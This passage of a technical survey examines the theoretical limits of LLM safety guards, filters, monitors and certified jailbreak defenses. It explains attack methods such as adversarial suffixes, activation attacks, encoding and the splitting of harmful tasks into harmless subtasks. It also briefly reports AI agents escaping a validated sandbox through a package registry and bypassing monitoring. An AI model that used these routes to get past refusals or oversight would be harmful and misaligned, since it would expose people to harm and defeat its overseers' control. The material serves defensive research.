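A function is surjective if every possible output comes from some input. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that the standard transformer design has this property when the attacker can choose the input embeddings freely. Modern transformers wrap each layer $f$ in the form

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)),$$

where LN, layer normalisation, rescales its input to a bounded size. The second term can therefore never be larger than some constant $M$.

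In one dimension, the layer is surjective because $x$ plus a bounded continuous term passes through every value as $x$ runs from far below zero to far above it. In higher dimensions, reaching a target $y$ means solving $x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The right-hand side always lies within $M$ of $y$, so it maps the closed ball of radius $M$ around $y$ into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this continuous map has a fixed point, which is an input that produces $y$. A stack of such layers is also surjective.

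The proof holds whatever the layers have learned, so safety training cannot remove the property. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated the property on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They found an input for which the last layer produced a 38-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which the model could not have seen in training.

The same example shows that surjectivity is weak evidence that a model has dangerous knowledge. The function that returns its input unchanged is also surjective. An attacker has to know a text already to find the input that produces it, so he does not need the model. But Jiang and Haghtalab point out that he may need to know only the beginning. If he can force a reply to start with "Sure, the answer is", the model may supply the rest.

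They also state that their theorems do not directly apply to prompts, for two reasons. Users can submit only finitely many prompts, which cannot produce every point of a continuous space. A chatbot also feeds each token of its reply back in as the next input, whereas the theorem for sequences applies only if the attacker can choose the embedding at every position. It applies more directly to image generators that start from random noise, if the attacker can choose the noise.

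### Counting prompts

For tokens, simple counting rules out surjectivity onto longer outputs. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^k$ prompts of $k$ tokens. If the model always takes the most probable token, each prompt has one output, so these prompts yield at most $V^k$ different outputs. There are $V^t$ strings of $t$ tokens, so when $t$ is greater than $k$, the share that the prompts can reach is at most

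$$V^{k-t}.$$

For ten-token prompts and eleven-token outputs, that is one string in 100,000.

Random sampling changes this only slightly. Any prompt can then produce any output with some probability, but at most one output per prompt can have a probability above one half. Prompts of $k$ tokens can therefore make at most $V^k$ outputs more likely than not.

The limit is much less restrictive for meaningful text, because nearly all strings are gibberish. If text carries about 5 bits per token, compared with 16.6 bits for a freely chosen token, there are about as many ten-token strings as there are plausible texts of 33 tokens. There would then be enough ten-token prompts, most of them gibberish, to reach every one of those texts. Thousands of differently worded answers may contain the same dangerous instructions, and an attacker needs to reach only one of them. The counting limit rules out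 complete control over what a model writes, but it does not guarantee that any particular harmful request will fail.

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a similarly named but opposite property, that for almost all settings of a transformer's parameters, two different prompts never lead to the same internal state at the last token. Tests on six models found no exceptions in billions of comparisons. The theorem implies that $k$-token prompts lead to $V^k$ different internal states, but not that those states lead to different replies. A model could give the same refusal to every prompt and still have a separate internal state for each.

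### How much output a bit of input controls

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how close an attacker can get to the counting limit. He chose random strings of tokens as targets and looked for inputs that would make a model produce them exactly. One attack replaced tokens at the start of the text, and the other directly changed the activations at those positions, just after the embedding step.

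On Pythia-70M, a very small open model, he had to replace about eight input tokens to control each output token. Changing the activations at a single position was enough to control about 24 output tokens. The activation attack is about 200 times stronger per position, but it also lets the attacker change far more bits. A token from this model's vocabulary carries 15.6 bits, while the activations at one position consist of 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits.

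The two attacks are much closer when measured in bits. Fixing one bit of output took about 8 bits of token input or about 22 bits of activations. By the counting argument, a method that works for most random targets needs about one bit of input per bit of output, so Fort's token attack used roughly eight times the minimum. His search tried every token at each position but went through the positions only once, so a more thorough search could come closer to the minimum.

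Fort compared the two kinds of attack on only this model. He tested attacks on activations alone in eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and in all but one, the attack needed 15 to 29 bits of input per bit of output. These models are tiny by current standards, and none had been trained to resist attacks.

He takes the results as support for an older hypothesis about image classifiers, that adversarial examples arise because the input has many more dimensions than the output. If so, refusal should be very easy to attack, since the choice between refusing and complying is a single bit and a prompt contains thousands. At a rate of eight input bits per output bit, half a token would be enough to flip the decision. But that rate was measured on random targets and cannot be applied to a trained decision, because a system might refuse a certain request however the user words it,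 and then no number of input bits would change the answer.

Fort describes tokenisation as "a very powerful defense" because it reduces what an attacker controls at each position from thousands of bits to about sixteen. Models that accept images lose part of this protection. Many convert an image into activations and insert these between the activations of the text, so an attacker who adjusts the pixels can move the model's internal state in directions that no typed prompt can.

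## Limits from computability and cryptography

Computability theory (the study of what algorithms can and cannot do) and cryptography both deal with strings directly, so their impossibility results do not require a distance between prompts or an embedding space. Most of these results concern guards and limit how well any program can separate harmful text from harmless text.

### Guards and decidable policies

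Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. They define a guard as a program that receives a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if a single algorithm can determine, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. They prove that if a model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

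An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. Conversely, given an exact guard, the following procedure decides the policy for any string $w$.

1. Run the model on all pairs of prompts and random seeds, in a fixed order, until it outputs $w$. The search must end, because the model can produce every string.
2. Give the guard $w$ together with the prompt that produced it.
3. Return the guard's verdict, which must be correct because $w$ is a genuine output for that prompt.

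If the policy is undecidable, every guard errs on infinitely many strings. If a guard erred on only finitely many, adding a list of exceptions would correct it, and the corrected guard would decide the policy.

A ban on certain phrases is decidable because a program can search the output for them, but policies about what a program does when it runs are usually undecidable. Suppose a policy forbids programs that ever delete the user's files. For any program $e$, one can write a new program that simulates $e$ without touching the files and deletes them if the simulation ends. The policy forbids the new program exactly when $e$ eventually stops. An algorithm that decided the policy would therefore decide which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can. The argument only requires a model that can produce these combined programs, not one that can produce every string.

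Amer and colleagues prove that a ban on messages that lead the reader to a harmful action is undecidable if the reader carries out every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No human reader can do this, and Amer and colleagues write that the result is "not a theorem about persuasion". For ordinary requests, decidability depends on how the company defines harm. If it defines harmful outputs as those that a particular classifier flags, the policy is decidable and the classifier is an exact guard, even if the definition is poor.

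Undecidability doesn't make jailbreaks inevitable either, because a guard can err only by blocking permitted outputs. To enforce the ban on deleting files, a guard could run each program in a sealed environment for up to a million steps and pass only those that finish without deleting anything. If the programs take no input, the guard never passes a forbidden one, but it blocks every safe program that runs longer. For an undecidable policy, any guard that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted outputs. Safety training can have the same effect. No algorithm can list all the safe programs without including unsafe ones, so if a model produces only safe programs, there must be infinitely many safe programs it can't produce.

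### Bounded outputs, average error and monitors

Real models have a maximum output length, so they have only finitely many possible outputs. A complete list of the forbidden ones therefore exists, and a guard could look up each output in it. For an undecidable policy, however, no algorithm can produce the correct list for every length limit, because it could then be used to decide whether any given string is forbidden by making the list for that string's length. The theorem does not show how hard it would be to build an exact guard for one particular limit.

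Deciding a bounded case can still take a great deal of computation. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) proved independently that no guard can block exactly those programs that behave like a given dangerous one. They also showed that when an agent's context, stored values and running time are limited, predicting whether it will behave unsafely is possible but PSPACE-complete. This means the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists expect such problems to take exponential time in the worst case, though many ordinary agents may be easier to analyse.

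*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves an impossibility result that still holds under a length limit. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible encoding a user describes, and that a forbidden text stays forbidden in encoded form if the user can decode it. Any string might then encode something forbidden, so a guard that checks only the output and has no information about what the user can decode must block everything or nothing. The lookup guard avoids this result because it enforces a fixed set of strings, whatever the reader can decode. A guard that also checks the prompt may detect the request for an encoding, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover such guards.

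Infinitely many errors can also be rare in practice. Amer and colleagues show that their theorem gives no positive lower bound on the average error. A guard can pass a finite list of permitted outputs and block everything else, like the earlier program that answers only a fixed list of harmless prompts. This guard never lets a forbidden output through. For any distribution of outputs and any $\delta > 0$, a long enough list keeps the probability of blocking a permitted output below $\delta$. Such a guard exists even for an undecidable policy, but then no single algorithm can pick out the permitted members of every finite set.

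A low average error does not protect against someone who chooses prompts to cause errors. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of uses comes from attackers, an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability $\sigma$, and each such output does at least $\lambda$ damage. The expected damage per use is then at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, whatever the average error on ordinary outputs. If one use in 10,000 is an attack and one attack in ten succeeds, a million uses lead to about ten forbidden outputs.

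A developer can monitor a program as it runs instead of judging it by its text. The monitor checks each action before the program takes it and can stop the program. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor, one that stops every violation and never interrupts a permitted program, exists if and only if the forbidden sequences of actions form a decidable set. If the policy forbids certain actions, such as deleting a file, the monitor only has to check whether the next action is one of them. This monitor is exact, even though no guard can tell from the text of every program whether it will ever delete a file. However, the monitor must have access to every action and be able to stop it.

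This is a theoretical reason to restrict the actions of agents, but it helps much less with a chatbot. If the violation is delivering a harmful text, the monitor must classify the text before the user sees it, so it must solve the same problem as the guard. A list of approved tools can have a similar gap. Franco and Gershenson show that if an approved tool is an interpreter, which runs any program given to it as data, an agent can run a dangerous program without calling an unapproved tool.

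### Gödel's theorem and padded prompts

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues more broadly, from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt.

The first step in the argument is to show that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts. If the set of forbidden prompts were finite, it would have a longest member. But adding a harmless sentence to the start of that prompt, with an instruction to ignore the sentence, would give a longer forbidden prompt with the same request, so no forbidden prompt can be the longest.

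The padding step is plausible for a model that accepts prompts of any length, but an infinite set can be easy to recognise. For example, infinitely many prompts contain the word "bomb", and a simple search identifies all of them.

Vassilev then uses a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. For a forbidden prompt $x$ and a number $n$, consider the statement that every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, so the statement is true of all but finitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of it for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs and output the first prompt with a valid proof. Apart from a fixed part, this program needs only about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$, so for large $n$ it is shorter than $n$ bits. This contradicts the proof that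 every program that outputs the prompt is longer than $n$ bits. For large $n$, the checker therefore cannot verify the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

The proof is sound for a checker that accepts only true statements, but the unprovable truth is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful. For example, the theorem applies to a policy that blocks exactly those prompts that contain the word "bomb", because no checker can prove that any of these prompts needs a very long program. Yet a word search enforces this policy perfectly, so it does not follow that some prompts will evade every policy. The theorem of Amer and colleagues handles this case correctly because the policy is decidable.

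The padding step fails when the context window is finite, because the longest prompt that fits leaves no room for padding. Vassilev gives a separate theorem for this case. If programs of at most $n$ bits can output every forbidden prompt, the statement about $x$ is false for every such prompt and so has no valid proof, and the theorem counts as satisfied. Otherwise the statement is true of some forbidden prompt, and the earlier argument applies.

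Guards that are themselves language models fall under the trivial case. The search program has to include the checker, so $n$ must be greater than the checker's length. A guard with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits. A prompt of a million tokens contains only about 17 million bits, and a program that prints it is hardly longer. The statement is therefore false of every prompt that fits in the window, for every $n$ large enough for the argument. Vassilev also advises defenders to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating their rules, which is good advice even without the theorem.

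### One jailbreak or none at all

A single working prompt proves that a system has a jailbreak, but no number of failed attempts proves that it has none, unless they cover every possible prompt. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, express this difference through the logical form of statements. Let $R(a, w)$ be a check that a program can always complete. For prompts, it could be whether system $a$ gives a forbidden output on prompt $w$ with a given random seed. The two forms are then

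$$\Sigma_1:\ \exists w\, R(a,w) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pi_1:\ \forall w\, \neg R(a,w).$$

If the policy is decidable, "this system has a jailbreak" is a $\Sigma_1$ statement and "this system has no jailbreak" is $\Pi_1$. "This theorem has a proof" is also $\Sigma_1$, because one correct proof settles it. Kang and Kim use this shared form to explain two events of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in October OpenAI published over 700 manuscripts of AI-generated mathematics. In both cases, an AI proposed candidates and needed only one to pass a program's check.

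Kang and Kim consider any computable method that proposes attacks on a program, tries a limited number and reports "none found" if they all fail. If no algorithm can decide which programs are unsafe, every such method, however good its search, wrongly reports "none found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would produce an algorithm that decides which programs are unsafe, as in the proof about guards. The result concerns a method applied to all programs, so it does not imply that a search of one particular chatbot will miss anything.

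For a single system with a finite context window, someone could in principle try every prompt, but there are about $10^{500{,}000}$ prompts of 100,000 tokens. The alternative is a proof that covers every case. Such a proof usually relies on a property that holds when the program starts, still holds after every step, and rules out a violation. Kang and Kim stress that undecidability does not prevent such proofs. It means no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but engineers have proved particular programs correct.

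Even then, the guarantee depends on the program that checks the proof, the consistency of the axioms, the formal definition of safety and the match between the mathematical model and the real system. In 2026 the developers of the proof checker Lean fixed several bugs, some of them found by OpenAI's AI systems, that could let it accept false proofs. For refusals, the definition of safety is probably the hardest part, since nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer that people would generally accept.

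The July breach shows how a real system can differ from the one assumed. OpenAI had tested and validated the agents' closed environment, but the agents got out through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access. An exact monitor has to observe every action, but that route bypassed the monitoring.

### Filters that are faster than the model

An exact guard may exist but be too slow to use. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters, which are guards that decide whether a prompt may reach the model. They prove, under four conditions, that for some models no fast filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

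- Innocent prompts vary a great deal, so that their distribution has high entropy.
- Time-lock puzzles are secure. These are cryptographic problems that take little time to create but a long, preset time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.
- The filter runs much faster than the model, too fast to solve the puzzles, and has no access to the model's internal workings when it judges a prompt.
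- The model is a suitable one. The proof modifies an ordinary model so that it responds to the disguised harmful prompts and behaves as before on nearly all innocent ones.

Under these conditions, a filter that accepts innocent prompts also accepts the harmful ones at almost the same rate. The filter must be much faster than the model. If the model takes about $t$ steps per token, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than roughly $t^{\epsilon}$ steps, for some unspecified $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\epsilon$ were one half and the model took a trillion steps per token, the theorem would cover only filters that take well under a million steps.

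The proof relies on a particular kind of puzzle that cryptographers have trusted for decades, although no one has proved it secure. Quantum algorithms can break it. Other kinds of puzzle may resist quantum attacks, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with those puzzles.

The condition on the model matters most for refusals. The theorem shows only that every fast filter fails for some models, and an ordinary chatbot has not been built to solve puzzles hidden in its prompts. Ball and colleagues grant that their constructed model may seem contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks. Their result is most worrying for anyone who must rely on a model from a developer they do not trust. It gives little reason to think that filters must fail for a model whose developer has honestly trained it to refuse.

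This proof no longer applies if the filter is as strong as the model. Such a filter, given a copy of the model, could run the copy on the prompt and block the prompt if the reply is harmful. The constructed model answers a disguised prompt much as the original model would answer the undisguised one, so a filter that can detect harmful replies would catch the disguised prompt. Running the copy roughly doubles the computation, and checking the model's actual reply instead takes less.

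Ball and colleagues object that anyone with a filter this strong could use it in place of the untrusted model, and that the filter would also need to be aligned. This objection is weaker against a filter that only reruns the model and checks the reply, because recognising a harmful reply may take much less ability than writing one. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Classifiers that read a model's activations use the results of the model's own computation, so they are not outside it in this sense.

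More computing time does not always help the filter. In two further versions of the theorem, the attacker either shares a secret key with the model or uses the model's public key. No polynomial-time filter can then recognise the harmful prompts without the secret key, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. These versions need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker. Another version covers filters that reword prompts, as in the Defense Trilemma, but it assumes that there are watermarks that survive the rewording.

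Ball and colleagues also proved that output filters can fail, even when they run longer than the model. In that proof, judging whether an output is harmful takes more computation than any efficient filter can do. This might describe a complex business plan whose harmful effects are hard to foresee. It does not fit weapon instructions well, because an attacker cannot use instructions that nobody can decode in a reasonable time.

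### Permitted answers that combine into a forbidden whole

A guard can classify every answer correctly and still fail to keep a forbidden text from a user. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the user can request parts of the text in separate conversations. Malicious software, for example, consists largely of functions that ordinary programs also need, so a model that refused to write them would be of little use to programmers. If the model does write them, no rule about single prompts or single outputs can stop a user from combining them. This involves no jailbreak, because the policy permits each answer.

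In theory, a user can learn a forbidden text one bit at a time even if the model is permitted only two outputs, provided that the model follows the necessary instructions and no rule about prompts blocks them. At 5 bits per token, a text of 1,000 tokens would take about 5,000 answers.

The user must know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. A model that can output every letter of the alphabet can supply the parts of any text, but only someone who already knows the text can put the letters in order. Glukhov and colleagues therefore say the practical risk must be judged case by case. It is greatest when the parts are hard to produce and easy to assemble.

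Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment in which Kothamasu and colleagues split harmful tasks into subtasks that looked harmless and put each to a model in a separate session. The models refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the complete tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the divided ones. These figures show that refusal depends heavily on how much of the task the model is given, but they do not measure how often the combined answers would have worked.

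A guarantee against such combinations has to limit what a user learns in total. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this by the change in the user's beliefs. Let $A$ be the set of forbidden answers to the question that the user really wants answered. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the user gives to answer $a$ beforehand, and $p(a \mid h)$ the probability after the conversations $h$. The leak is

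$$\sum_{a \in A} p(a \mid h)\,\log_2\frac{p(a \mid h)}{p(a)}.$$

If $A$ contains one answer and the user's confidence in it rises from 25% to 90%, the leak is about 1.7 bits. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if no single reply leaks more than $\epsilon$ on average, $k$ replies leak at most $k\epsilon$ plus a term for the dependence between the replies. That term is zero if, for example, the model's answers are deterministic.

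They also describe a simple way to meet such a limit, which is to give the model's real answer with some probability $t$ and a blank reply otherwise. Suppose the worst single answer would leak 2 bits and the company wants to limit the total over 100 questions to 1 bit. Each reply may then leak only 0.01 bits on average, so $t$ is $0.01/2$, and honest users and attackers alike get a real answer to one question in 200.

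A less crude method could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that every method with such a limit restricts what honest users can learn. The restriction is mild only if honest users want different information than attackers do, or if the answers make attackers more confident of something harmless. The company would also have to enforce the limit of 100 questions, which is difficult if one person can open several accounts or take the remaining questions to another company's model.

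## Guarantees that hold over token strings

Some guarantees hold for every prompt in a stated set, but the sets are often small. Most of these guarantees apply to guards, narrow chatbots or the actions of agents rather than to the text a general-purpose chatbot generates.

### Erasing tokens and checking again

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called erase-and-check, which runs a filter several times on each prompt. The filter labels prompts as harmful or harmless. The simplest version of erase-and-check has three steps.

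1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat until $d$ tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the filter labels any of these $d+1$ strings as harmful.

Suppose an attacker takes a harmful prompt $P$ and adds a string $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens to the end. At some point the erasing removes exactly $\alpha$ and leaves $P$. If the filter flags $P$, erase-and-check therefore blocks $P + \alpha$. The argument works for every possible $\alpha$ and makes no assumption about how the filter works. If the filter's answers are random, the chance of blocking $P + \alpha$ is at least the chance that the filter flags $P$. Averaging over a collection $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful prompts gives

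$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}[\text{filter}(P)] \quad \text{for all } |\alpha| \le d,$$

where 1 stands for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless".

The right-hand side involves no attack, so one can measure it on ordinary harmful prompts. Llama 2, instructed to act as a filter, flagged 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests. Without the erasing, an automated search reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero by adding only 12 tokens. With up to 20 erasures, the proof guarantees that the rate on the 120 test requests stays at 100% for any suffix of up to 20 tokens.

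The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table gives the number for a 100-token prompt and up to 20 added tokens.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Filter runs |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| In two blocks of up to 20 tokens each | about 1.3 million |
| Scattered anywhere | about $7 \times 10^{20}$ |

For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the number grows in proportion to $d$ for suffixes, $(nd)^k$ for $k$ blocks and roughly $n^d$ for scattered tokens. On prompts of about 14 tokens, the DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds to guard against two scattered tokens and 28 seconds to guard against six.

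The certificate covers only harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues reason that users have little reason to make their own harmless prompts look harmful. Leaving harmless prompts out makes the guarantee for harmful ones much stronger, because a single flagged string is enough to block a prompt. A majority vote over the shortened strings could certify at most $d/2$ added tokens. It would also need the filter to flag most of those strings, even though a request soon loses its meaning as tokens are removed.

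Erase-and-check also blocks some harmless prompts. "How can I kill a person in a video game?" is harmless, but erasing its last few tokens leaves "How can I kill a person", so erase-and-check blocks it even if the filter labels every string correctly. Each additional run of the filter adds another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless strings, independently each time, 21 runs per prompt would block 2% of harmless prompts and 1,800 runs would block about 83%.

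In tests with up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version let through 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. But those prompts were easy. ChatGPT wrote them when asked for safe and useful prompts, and they cover subjects such as solar energy and Halloween. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would probably be blocked more often.

More seriously, the certificate applies only when the filter already flags the original prompt. An attacker who can choose any prompt can reword a request until the filter misses it, and erasing tokens may then not help. The attacker can also get outside the certificate by adding $d+1$ tokens or by misspelling a word, which is a substitution, not an addition.

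### Averaging over random changes

Randomised smoothing does cover substitutions. A guard makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs a detector on each and averages the scores. If $f(z)$ is the detector's score for a string $z$, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, the smoothed score of a prompt $x$ is

$$g(x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, f(z),$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the noise turns $x$ into $z$. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, analyse noise that alters each token independently with probability $\beta$, either by masking it or by replacing it with a random other token.

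Suppose an attacker substitutes $d$ tokens and the noise is masking. The noise hides all $d$ substitutions in a given copy with probability $\beta^d$, and that copy then looks just like a masked copy of the original prompt. The attacker can influence the score only through the remaining copies.

To find the lowest score the attacker could reach, Chen and colleagues assume only that the detector's average on the original prompt is $g(x) = p_A$, and look for the least favourable detector with that average. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which items are chosen by weight and value. Each possible copy $z$ is an item. Its weight is its probability under the original prompt, $p(z \mid x)$, and its value is its probability under the attacked prompt, $p(z \mid x_{\text{adv}})$. The least favourable detector flags copies with a total weight of exactly $p_A$ and the smallest possible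 total value. Since it may flag a copy partially, with a score between 0 and 1, the solution is to take copies in increasing order of value per unit of weight until their total weight reaches $p_A$.

With masking, there are only two kinds of item. Copies that still show at least one of the $d$ original tokens have a total weight of $1 - \beta^d$ and no value, because the attacked prompt can never produce them. The other copies have a total weight of $\beta^d$ and the same value as weight. The least favourable detector takes the worthless copies first, so

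$$g(x_{\text{adv}}) \ge p_A - (1 - \beta^d).$$

For $\beta = 0.1$ and two substitutions, $\beta^d$ is 0.01, so a detector that flags 99.5% of the copies of the original prompt must flag at least 0.5% of the copies of the attacked one. The calculation for random replacement follows the same steps but has more kinds of item.

A guaranteed score of 0.5% is useful only if the guard blocks prompts with scores that low. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, so the guard blocks a prompt if about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. To detect a score that low with 99% confidence, a guard that samples copies must run its detector on about 100,000 copies of every prompt. The certified radius also depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, with $\beta = 0.1$, the formula requires $p_A = 1$ to certify even one substitution. In a check on six set-ups, raising the threshold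 to 0.1 reduced the average certified radius to zero. Chen and colleagues chose the low threshold by testing harmless chat prompts, but acknowledge that this does not establish how many harmless prompts it would block in general.

At the low threshold, the average certified radius on 50 AdvBench requests was 2.02 substitutions for a GPT-4o detector with random replacement and 1.54 for a Llama-3-8B detector. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence, because the researchers estimated $p_A$ from a million random copies.

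A radius of two substitutions is small, but a much larger one would be undesirable for such short requests. For each request, Chen and colleagues judged how many tokens someone would have to change to remove the harmful meaning. They found that a request was certain to stay harmful only up to an average of 2.12 substitutions. A guard with a larger radius would have to block prompts that had become harmless.

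They also ran a test designed for suffix attacks. They added 20 repetitions of a padding string to the end of each request and applied noise to everything after the tenth token. With $\beta = 0.25$ and random replacement, the Llama-3-8B detector had an average radius of 6.41. This radius counts substitutions in the noisy region, including the padding. The certificates do not cover insertions or deletions, so they do not guarantee that an attacker can add any six tokens without effect.

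The inequality for masking also sets an upper limit on these radii. Even when $p_A = 1$, the guaranteed score is only $\beta^d$, which must stay above the threshold.

| Share of tokens masked | Average certified radius | Largest radius the inequality allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.87 | 4 |
| 25% | 6.57 | 7 |
| 50% | 12.35 | 14 |
| 100% | unlimited | unlimited |

The averages are close to the limits, so a better detector could hardly improve them. In the last row, the detector sees only the first ten tokens, so later tokens can't affect its decision. It also can't detect a harmful request that begins after the tenth token. Chen and colleagues warn that the unlimited radius is misleading, because a short addition can change what a request means.

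Longer prompts do not remove the limit. When the researchers repeated each request five times, they estimated that its meaning would survive 14.6 substitutions on average. With 25% masking, the certified radius rose only to 6.84, again just below seven. They suggest varying the noise with each token's importance, but nobody has yet found a practical way to calculate tight certificates for such noise.

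### Guarantees that assume a fragile attack

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents SmoothLLM, which applies smoothing to a chatbot's responses instead of a detector's scores. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and gets the model's response to every copy. It then takes a majority vote on whether the responses are jailbroken and returns a response that agrees with the majority.

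SmoothLLM's original certificate assumes that the attacker has added a "$k$-unstable" suffix, meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change. Suppose that a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and that SmoothLLM makes several copies and changes 24 characters at random in each. In any one copy, the probability that at least eight of the changes fall in the suffix is 86%. If $k$ is 8, the attack fails on that copy with at least this probability, and a vote over the copies makes a successful defence more likely still.

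Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found that it rarely holds. Attack success fell gradually as more characters changed, without dropping to zero. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, "$(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable", under which a copy with at least $k$ changes in the suffix still produces a jailbreak with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If $X$ is the number of random changes that fall in the suffix, the chance $\alpha$ that the attack fails on one copy satisfies

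$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[X \ge k].$$

In the example, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ lowers the guaranteed chance from 86% to 82%. A vote over ten copies then succeeds with probability above 99%.

The certificate's calculation about random copies is correct, but it depends on an unproved claim about attacks, because the value of $\varepsilon$ has to come from measurements. For one attack on Llama 2, Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted a success rate of $0.292e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$ after $k$ character changes. On this curve, 4.4% of attacks still succeed after six changes, and the rate never falls below 1.3%, so no choice of $k$ would justify an $\varepsilon$ of 1%. The fit also describes only the suffixes they tested. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence, but a real attacker could look for a prompt that still works after character changes, such as a plainly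 worded request with a misleading story around it.

The certificate for the character noise needs no such claim. Chen and colleagues applied it to their GPT-4o detector and certified an average of 3.84 character substitutions.

Two methods from 2026 have related problems. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, first disrupt each copy and then repair it, for example by paraphrasing or correcting the spelling, so that the model receives normal text. They prove that the vote leads to a refusal with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ if a single copy leads to one with probability

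$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}}.$$

For a vote over 100 copies to have a 99% chance of refusal, $\alpha$ must be at least 65%. Voting can therefore make a defence that usually works into one that nearly always works, but the theorem does not show that $\alpha$ is above one half for every attack. If an attacker finds a prompt with $\alpha = 40\%$, voting helps the attacker, because a single copy would lead to a refusal 40% of the time and a vote over 100 copies only about 3% of the time.

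Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, make no assumption about fragile attacks. They assume that the attacker cannot alter the chat template and changes at most $R$ of the user's $n$ tokens. Their method shows the model $k$ randomly chosen user tokens at a time, hides the others and takes a majority vote. If the attacker changes $r$ tokens, a random selection avoids all of them with probability

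$$\rho = \binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The attacker can move at most a fraction $1-\rho$ of the votes from one side to the other, so the winning margin has to be greater than $2(1-\rho)$. Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem and algorithm use $1 - 2\rho$, which is smaller by 1. This difference invalidates their reported radii. With 70% of the tokens visible, $\rho$ is 0.3 for a single changed token, so the margin would have to be greater than 1.4, but no margin can exceed 1. For example, a model might refuse every selection that lacks a particular trigger token. It refuses the original prompt unanimously, but after the attacker changes one token to the trigger, 70% of the votes switch.

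The correct condition can certify robustness to even one changed token only if the model sees fewer than half of the user's tokens. If the model sees 10% of them, the condition can certify robustness to at most six changes. At that level, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was 34.2%, compared with 68.3% when it saw 90% of the tokens.

### A second model that never sees the prompt

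A bound can hold for all prompts if something outside the attacker's control limits the responses. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) limits them with an algorithm called VALID, which uses two language models. The main model, $L$, is a capable general model. The second model, the guide $G$, is small and trained only on text from the intended subject, and it never sees the prompt.

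1. $L$ proposes a response $y$ to the prompt $x$.
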